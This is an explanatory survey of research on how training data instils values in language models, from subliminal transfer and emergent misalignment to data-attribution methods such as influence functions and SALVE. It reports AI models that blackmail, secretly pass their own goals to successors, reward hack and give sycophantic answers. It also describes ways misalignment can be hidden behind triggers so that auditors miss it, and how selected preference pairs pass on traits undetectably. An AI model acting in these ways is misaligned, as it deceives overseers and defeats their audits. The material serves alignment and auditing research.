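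Logit-linear selection passes on a trait without a teacher writing anything. It starts from an existing collection of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt *p*, a preferred response *r*⁺ and a rejected response *r*⁻. Developers use such pairs to train models to favour better answers. The method gives each pair a score, as Feng and colleagues describe:

*w* = [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

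Here π is the probability that the teacher gives a response, and *s* is a system prompt such as an instruction to love owls. The first bracket measures how strongly the teacher favours the preferred response over the rejected one with the instruction, and the second measures the same thing without it. Suppose the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are −40 and −43 with the instruction, and −41 and −42 without it. The score is then 3 − 1 = 2, so the instruction makes the preferred response e², or about 7.4, times as probable relative to the rejected one, even if neither response mentions owls.

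A student trained only on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the trait without ever receiving the instruction. In each pair, the preferred response is the one that an owl-loving model would be slightly more likely to give, and these small preferences add up. Subliminal learning works similarly, since the lists that a teacher writes under an instruction are, on average, more probable with that instruction than without it, but selection uses text that already exists.

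Aden-Ali and colleagues, who introduced logit-linear selection in 2026, found that the selected pairs can also affect students other than the model that scored them. This may be because an instruction shifts different models' preferences between the same two readable responses in similar ways. The owl vector's effect on numbers, by contrast, is specific to one model.

Restricting the student also strengthened this effect. Training on preference pairs usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Feng and colleagues found that a larger penalty increased the transfer. With a small penalty, students barely acquired the preference. The influence of rank is less clear. In Feng's earlier post, transfer rose with rank on two of its three tests, but in the November paper, low ranks worked at least as well as high ones and better than full fine-tuning.

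Because the selected pairs all come from an ordinary dataset, an auditor may find nothing unusual in any of them. The auditor would learn more by comparing the selected pairs with those left out, but this requires access to the original dataset.

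## How readable content changes a model's values

Much of the text that shapes a model's values is obviously related to those values, unlike the lists of numbers from which a student model can acquire a preference for owls. A model trained on essays against factory farming could pick up the essays' facts, vocabulary, confident tone or opinions. Researchers change one of these at a time to find out which carry over into the model's judgements.

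### Measuring a value

Because a value is a stable tendency, it has to be measured across many prompts. A single answer is poor evidence, since a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure a model's value on a topic by its average stance:

value on a topic = average of (P(support), P(neutral), P(oppose)) over many prompts and answers

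The study used 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. If a model's averages move from 0.3 support, 0.6 opposition and 0.1 neutral to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 during training, its support has risen by 0.2.

Other tests make the model choose between two prepared answers or put it in a situation where it has to act. A model's statements and actions can disagree, so the results can depend on which test is used.

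### Advocacy and description

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) studied which linguistic features of writing about animal welfare change a model's judgements. They built 1,000 pairs of short passages. The passages in each pair share a topic but differ in one of ten features. For example, in a pair that tests moral vocabulary, one passage calls freeing trapped animals a moral duty and the other calls it a protocol.

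For each feature, they used LoRA to fine-tune one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another copy on the 100 without it, and repeated this with five random seeds. They then gave the models 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. Both answers acknowledge the concern for animals, but only one reaches a pro-welfare conclusion. The score is:

preference = average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer − the same average for the other answer

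The two answers share most of their animal-welfare vocabulary, so a model can't get a high score just because it has become more likely to predict words such as "cruelty". An earlier version of the study had this problem because it measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted questions about animal welfare. The apparent effects of moral vocabulary and hedging nearly disappeared once the paired passages used the same welfare terms.

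The table shows the score after training on passages with each feature minus the score after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
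| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First-person perspective | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes one. The results for moral vocabulary fit this conclusion well, but the results for other features fit it less well. Their sample passage for certainty states that sensors have confirmed that an animal is present, and their sample evaluative passage praises a worker's speed. Neither passage expresses a position on how people should treat animals.

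The models may have learned a confident tone as well as a pro-welfare opinion. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers in their test are slightly more declarative and that the alternatives contain more concessions. A model fine-tuned on confident sentences might favour the pro-welfare answer because it sounds more confident. Training on confident passages about an unrelated subject would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't do this.

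Before fine-tuning, both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's initial score was 0.774. Of the passages containing each of the ten features, only those with moral vocabulary, evaluative claims or severe harm raised it. Passages with emotion words lowered it to 0.656, and those without them lowered it to 0.485, so the positive effect of emotion words means only that they weakened Llama's existing preference less. Mistral's preference was harder to weaken, and most of its scores stayed near or slightly above where they started.

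### Insecure code and implied intent

Training data that expresses no opinions can still change a model's values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to respond to programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

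*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in the original study. One dataset contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned.

The classroom control suggests that the vulnerable code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. A well-meaning assistant might write such code for a teacher who asks for it, but an assistant that slips it into a stranger's program probably means harm. The models apparently learned from the intent that the answers implied.

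The training loss suggests how this could happen. If the user asks for vulnerable code, the original model probably already gives such code a fairly high probability, so the gradients are small. If the user asks for an ordinary program, the model gives flawed code a much lower probability, so the gradients are larger. Training can raise that probability by making the assistant more malicious in general, which also changes its answers on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites research by Soligo and colleagues that found broad misalignment easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

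Models may already have a representation of a malicious character that fine-tuning can strengthen. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features. One of them, a toxic persona, most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) connects such features to stories about villains in pretraining data.

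Later studies found that the classroom control doesn't always prevent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which training on the classroom dataset increased misalignment, though less than training on the ordinary insecure-code dataset did. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom dataset and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the classroom requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version of the questions. When GPT-4o was trained on the classroom dataset, only 0.3% of its answers to the reworded questions were misaligned. Stating a legitimate purpose therefore reduces the effect and may limit it to similar contexts.

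The subject and format of fine-tuning data rarely cause emergent misalignment on their own. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 fine-tuned models whose data matched a harmful dataset in subject and format but had harmless answers. On average, their misalignment scores hardly changed (−0.023), while models trained on the harmful datasets scored 0.229 higher. One model trained on secure code rose by 0.275, but none of the others rose by more than 0.090.

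### AI discourse in pretraining

Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist control. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed mainly in what their data contained about AI. For some models, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which an AI system chooses either an aligned or a misaligned action in a high-stakes situation.

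Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. All the models had the same post-training, which was fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 preference pairs. The last two columns use different system prompts.

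| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After, "AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
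| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

Adding aligned documents throughout pretraining lowered the rate by 35.5 percentage points compared with ordinary web text. After post-training, the difference was 28.6 points with the "AI assistant" prompt, 24.2 with the longer prompt and 21.7 without a system prompt, so about 60 to 80% of the effect remained. Misaligned documents added at the end raised the rate by 28.8 points before post-training and by 6.5 to 10.8 points afterwards, so post-training removed most of their effect.

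The model that trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Pretraining was too expensive for them to repeat with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

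The synthetic documents described the same kinds of situation as the test questions, and most of the documents' effect may depend on that similarity. The aligned documents also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions that the researchers had not used to write the documents. But fiction about kind AI companions worked much less well. The aligned documents also had little effect on broad personality traits such as extraversion, and they didn't protect models from emergent misalignment in later fine-tuning.

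OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used some of the same documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini before the model was trained to reason. On the original questions, aligned documents still gave better results than misaligned ones, but the difference was smaller. In most conversation tests, the two kinds of document led to similar behaviour, and in tests where the model had to act, neither made a significant difference on average. The model was larger than those of Tice and colleagues and its post-training included reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show which change weakened the effect.

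Anthropic had more success with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and stories about admirable AI systems. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on both, and how often it resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario fell from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, improvements from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

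### Whether later training replaces a value

Fine-tuning datasets that developers use mainly to teach models to follow instructions can also change the models' values. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The model's average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they used Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15 instead. These changes fit the data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

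Training on preference pairs then changed the model's values less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, although two of the three training methods raised support on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in ordinary preference data usually take similar stances, so training on them should have little effect on the model's stance. With pairs that took opposing stances, one method, direct preference optimization, raised support on immigration by 0.53. Another method, which penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned model, left it almost unchanged. So a value may survive later training simply because the later data doesn't contradict it.

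Google DeepMind similarly found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

Training that opposes a value can hide it without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment in a misaligned model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The misalignment almost disappeared on standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model, although the later training had removed most of the misalignment there too.

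Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations hid much more of the misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% code and 10% conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25.0% with the Python prompt. An auditor who used only the standard questions would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

How quickly a misaligned model recovers is weak evidence about what remains in it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that realignment at first seemed almost immediate, partly because the aligned and misaligned examples differed in length. Models could still be misaligned and realigned repeatedly after the study corrected for length. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that moving a model back towards data from an earlier stage of training was easier than moving it forward, which suggests that later training leaves some earlier tendencies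 in place.

Later training can also reverse a model's decisions without changing its stated values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes according to a fictional charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter lowered this to 13%. In conversation, answers from both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often.

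### Keeping an attitude but losing the wording

In several of these experiments, the model learned something more general than its training text. The insecure code contained no praise of Nazis, and the aligned documents improved answers to questions that the researchers had not used to write them. One explanation is that the training examples use different words but imply the same attitude. The gradients for particular words partly cancel, while those for the shared attitude add up. The model can then keep the attitude even if it can't reproduce any of the training sentences.

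Training examples can change a model's values even when they have little in common on the surface. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset that mixed 90 answers fitting Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers and also gave misaligned answers to other questions. The model had combined the separate details into a character, but it adopted that character only when the prompt asked for the same unusual answer format as the 90 examples.

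The training text isn't always lost, though. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's activations can reveal the subject of its fine-tuning data. A model can also remember the wording of a text without adopting the attitude it expresses. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

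*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar gap between a model's stated attitude and its later behaviour. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models described it favourably, but still became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning taught them to do it. Telling the models during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations more predictably than they override existing ones, such as the link between reward hacking and bad intentions.

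Other changes stayed narrow because the training data included counterexamples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Training on the harmless recipes penalized general malice, and a recipe contained poison exactly when it was for fish. A dataset of only insecure code has no such counterexamples, so training on it doesn't penalize a broad change. Counterexamples would also explain why the mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations produced misalignment mainly in answers that resembled code.

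Demonstrations without reasons can also have narrow effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant declined to act unethically in situations much like those in their test, but the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, produced a similar improvement. The model trained on that dataset also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than models trained on situations close to the original test.

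Neither explanation fully accounts for the results with the charter. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents describing all seven of its rules, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five. Every example favoured the charter, and the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. But compared with training without the charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the other two rules rose only from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model only from 26% to 37%.

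## Tracing a value back to the data that caused it

In the experiments on animal welfare, insecure code and stories about AI, researchers chose the text first and then measured its effect on a model's values. An auditor usually starts with a value the model already has and tries to find which of billions of training documents caused it. This is called data attribution. The most direct method is to remove one document, retrain the model and compare the two models, but doing this for every document would take billions of training runs. Influence functions instead estimate the result from the gradients of a single trained model.

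### The influence function

The formula is:

influence of *z* on *z′* = g(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *z′* is the query, the behaviour to explain, such as an answer that puts wild birds above crops. g(*z*) and g(*z′*) are the gradients of the trained model's loss on the training example and the query. H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures that gives, for every pair of weights, how fast the slope of the average training loss along one weight changes as the other weight changes.

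At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all the examples cancel. After *z* is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, so the weights move until they do. H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts the missing gradient into that movement, and g(*z′*) converts the movement into a change in the loss on the query. The influence divided by the number of training examples estimates how much the query's loss would rise after retraining without *z*. A positive influence therefore means that *z* supported the answer.

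A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows what each term does. It predicts whether an essay argues for protecting its subject, and its output is *a* for essays about buildings and *a* + *b* for essays about animals. The training data has 50 essays of each kind. The label is 1 for the 10 building essays and 30 animal essays that argue for protection, and 0 for the rest. The loss is half the squared error. Training gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, so the model predicts 0.2 for buildings and 0.6 for animals.

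The query is a new animal essay that argues for protection. The prediction is 0.4 too low, so the loss is 0.08 and the gradient is (−0.4, −0.4). An animal essay in the training data that argues for protection has the same gradient. A building essay that argues for protection has the gradient (−0.8, 0), because *b* plays no part in its prediction. With a semicolon between rows, the curvatures are:

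H = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] and H⁻¹ = [2, −2; −2, 4]

For the animal essay, H⁻¹g(*z*) is (0, −0.8) and the influence is 0.32. With 100 training examples, the formula predicts that removing this essay would raise the query's loss by 0.0032. Retraining without it raises the loss by 0.0033.

For the building essay, H⁻¹g(*z*) is (−1.6, 1.6). Removing the essay would lower *a* and raise *b* by the same amount. This leaves the prediction for animals unchanged, so the influence is zero. The Hessian accounts for how the other examples make up for a missing one. If we left out H⁻¹ and just multiplied the gradients, both essays would score 0.32.

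### Approximating the Hessian

A language model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula also requires training to have reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train large networks to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula computable, but it then no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out. The effect itself varies with the randomness of training and can miss what a group of similar examples does together.

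Researchers compress the gradients with random projections, which approximately preserve the dot products between them, and replace the Hessian with something simpler. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three such methods. GradSim ignores curvature and scores a training example by how closely its gradient's direction matches that of the query's gradient. In the two-weight example, GradSim would give the animal essay a score of 1 and the irrelevant building essay 0.71.

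TrackStar uses both training examples and queries to estimate how strongly gradients vary in each direction, and gives less weight to the directions where they vary most. These include directions that nearly every sentence shares, perhaps because they reflect ordinary grammar.

K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time. For each layer, it stores one table describing the layer's inputs and another describing the error signals that reach its outputs, and it assumes that the inputs and error signals are independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table of curvatures would have 10¹² entries. K-FAC's two tables have a million entries each.

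TrackStar and K-FAC each need an extra pass over the training data to estimate the curvature. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids extra passes by saving the gradients that training computes and normally discards, but only the developer can save them, and only during training.

Another family of methods follows all of training instead of looking only at the final weights, so it doesn't assume that training converged. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by leaving an example out of one training step and rerunning the steps after it. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always use the AdamW optimizer. For GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true influence from 0.37 to 0.73 at one learning rate. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the corrected method's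 correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested but only 0.28 at the highest. The errors also add up over later steps, so the influence of text from early in training is the hardest to estimate.

### A test in which the answer is known

Attribution methods are hard to judge when nobody knows which examples caused a behaviour, so Sindlinger and colleagues created cases where they knew the cause. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, trained one model on the full text and another on the remainder, and checked that the second model lacked the corresponding ability. They then tested whether the methods, applied to the first model, would pick out the removed sentences.

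The experiments covered four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts, in GPT-2-style models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. One phenomenon was the use of words such as "anymore" that need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The model trained on the full 5.6 billion tokens preferred the grammatical sentence in 86% of pairs. When the relevant sentences were removed from the training data, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 5.6 billion tokens, removal brought accuracy close to chance or below it for every phenomenon except the one in sentences such as "There are few cars". The filter probably missed some examples of that one.

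Facts were much harder to remove. A model trained on Wikipedia was correct on 20.5% of the facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. When the team removed every sentence that contained both names, and many that contained only one, the model trained on the remaining text was 3.2 percentage points less accurate. The attribution test therefore used only 261 facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

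The team scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten had the property. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, reaching 86% for "there are" sentences, about half for question word order and for words such as "anymore", and 30% for pronouns such as "himself". TrackStar did best on facts, reaching 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for the Wikipedia model. GradSim was the weakest throughout.

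K-FAC may be right to rank a sentence highly even if it lacks the target property. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", and most of the other grammatical examples that K-FAC ranked highly had a similarly related construction. The results for facts are harder to defend. For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names, and 66% contained only one. Overlapping with these groups, 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to a step that gives all gradients the same length, which increases the weight of a single name in a very short text.

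The score also depends on having an incorrect sentence to compare with. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked poorly for "himself" and "anymore". An auditor investigating a value has no obvious incorrect sentence that differs in only one word. The study trained each model once, and all its models were small.

### Keyword search and disagreement between methods

BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, takes far less computation than influence methods and is often better at finding training examples that state a fact. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found in 2022 that BM25 beat a gradient-based method at this task, and Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that it also beat TrackStar. In the Sindlinger team's own test, BM25 recovered "himself" sentences perfectly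 but did worse than influence methods on facts. That comparison was unfair to BM25 because the correct and incorrect sentences differed only in the answer, so subtracting one score from the other removed the rest of the fact from the search. BM25 did much better when the team used only the correct sentence.

Keyword search finds documents that state a fact, but the model may have learned the fact from other documents. A model may answer "Paris" partly because the name appeared in thousands of unrelated training sentences. BM25's success therefore doesn't prove that influence methods are wrong about causes. But a search engine could produce a list of relevant-looking documents without using the model, so an auditor shouldn't present such a list as evidence of influence.

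Different methods also produce different lists. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) applied 12 methods to 35 fine-tuned models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. An easier test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Chance accuracy was 50%, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when the two methods were of the same kind.

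Even among gradient methods, rankings with and without the Hessian had almost no average correlation, although each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. The prediction test could reverse a ranking if that improved the match, so the two methods may have ordered documents in the same direction for some queries and in opposite directions for others. An auditor needs the direction to tell whether a document encouraged or discouraged a value. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make, which is a reason to choose a method before seeing the results.

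### Measuring influence on a concept

A value is harder to query than a fact, because no single answer represents it. If an auditor uses one answer about battery cages as the query, the formula looks for text that makes those exact words more likely, including words that have nothing to do with animals. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on an answer with the strength of a concept in the model's activations:

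influence on a concept = ∇(**v** · activations)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(*z*)

The vector **v** is the direction in the activations that represents the concept. A researcher can find this direction with a probe. ∇ is the gradient, so the first term measures how each weight affects the concept's strength while the model processes the query. The rest of the formula is unchanged.

In the clearest example, a model gave a violent answer to a question about revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks and free speech. Ordinary influence functions turned up training text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Measuring influence on an "evil" direction instead turned up text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

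To test the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, such as good and bad medical advice. They removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned the model again and had another language model score its answers for evil. The concept method worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the top-ranked 10 to 20% sometimes produced a more harmful model than training on everything. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score near 1 out of 100, and training on the top-ranked examples gave a score about ten times higher.

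The advantage was smaller on real conversations written by volunteers. There the concept method did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than a tenth of the data, but slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when they kept very little. The simplest method gave the best result. It uses no gradients and measures only how strongly each example activates the concept direction. Training on the 5% of conversations that this method rated safest gave the same score for following instructions as training on all of them, and lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8. The method was also 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked nothing like the trait, such as incorrect mathematics solutions.

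### Villains in the pretraining data

Vetter and colleagues used concepts to study where emergent misalignment comes from. They analyzed four open models with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on harmful advice than after fine-tuning on good advice in the same field. To test whether a feature mattered, they added it to a well-behaved model's activations. One feature in Gemma 3 27B normally responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" version of itself. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

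The team ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, sarcastic opinion pieces and advice on getting around restrictions. Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases.

However, these human-written documents didn't make models coherently misaligned. Even after the team matched them with suitable user requests, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and about a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration raised the rate to 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0% under the same settings. The subject of the documents contributed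 to the effect, but so did the format or the machine-written style, and the study can't separate those two.

The main limitation, which Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, is that strong activation is a correlation, so these documents may not have taught the model the feature. The million documents came from an open collection similar to the models' pretraining data, which isn't public, so nobody knows which of them the models trained on. The team identified a kind of text that may have shaped the features, but confirming this would require pretraining a model without such text, which they couldn't afford.

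### Causes spread across a whole dataset

Filtering works when a limited group of examples causes a behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a version of OLMo 2 7B that began to comply with certain harmful requests after training on preference pairs. Removing the pairs flagged by a probe and retraining the model greatly reduced this behaviour.

The same approach failed to explain sycophancy in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model gave a correct answer and then abandoned it when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on about 260,000 preference pairs. Only 11 of those pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs with a probe had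 little effect.

The cause was the choice of teachers. In half the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic, and training on the contrast between them passed the tendency on. The sycophancy rate was 35% when the researchers trained on these pairs alone, and 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. This is strong causal evidence, but no individual pair contains the cause, so a ranking of documents would not have identified it.

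*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar failure with the phrase "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents in a fine-tuning dataset contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% of documents that attribution methods ranked highest did not make the model say the phrase any less often.

Documents may also be the wrong unit of attribution. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study by Coalson and colleagues of toxic language in a small model. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while penalizing short clusters of influential words, about 2% of all tokens, reduced it by a factor of four to ten. Many of the influential documents were harmless apart from a few words.

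Reinforcement learning complicates attribution further because the model trains on answers it has just written. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a habit by rewarding a small model for responding to one made-up word with another, "QZXBT". Attribution methods found the responsible answers at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the habit, worked about as well and matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. The extra reward made the model's answers to a prompt differ in score, and only such differences produce a gradient, so gradient size indicated when the rewards had been given. Much better evidence than any of these rankings comes from a closely matched earlier experiment, in which Nautiyal retrained the model without the rewarded answers. The habit became 15 to 35 percentage points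 less common, while removing the same number of other answers changed nothing.

### Which prompt would explain a dataset?

Looking for relevant documents does not work for subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces SALVE, a method for this case. SALVE searches for the system prompt that makes the original model best predict the whole dataset, rather than scoring documents.

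Suppose a teacher with the system prompt *s\** wrote the answers. If the original model instead has the prompt *s*, its average loss on those answers is:

average loss = entropy of the teacher's answers + KL(teacher's answers ‖ model's answers with prompt *s*)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are and does not depend on *s*. The KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are the same. The teacher is the original model with the prompt *s\**, so *s\** gives the lowest possible loss. No other prompt gives the same probabilities, by an extension of the proof that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. A large enough dataset therefore identifies its prompt exactly, even if every answer is a list of numbers.

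The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data and a perfect search through every possible prompt. SALVE only approximates that search:

1. It learns a "soft prompt" of 128 vectors by gradient descent. These vectors take the place of words in the system prompt, and the model's weights don't change.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, which usually turns the vectors into readable sentences.
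3. It builds the written prompt one sentence at a time. In each round it keeps the four best versions so far, tries 16 continuations of each, and scores them by the model's loss on 256 examples from the dataset.

The researchers tested SALVE on lists of numbers from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, running it five times for each animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs, compared with 7 for an earlier method based on the same idea and none for seven other methods. The average loss was 0.516 with the model's default prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompt and 0.410 with the true prompt, so SALVE closed about three-quarters of the gap between the default and true prompts.

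Llama models hardly acquire animal preferences from a prompted teacher's numbers, but SALVE could still identify the animal from those numbers. The researchers suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA makes it hard for a student to learn something equivalent to a new prompt. When they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens, the Llama students acquired the preference.

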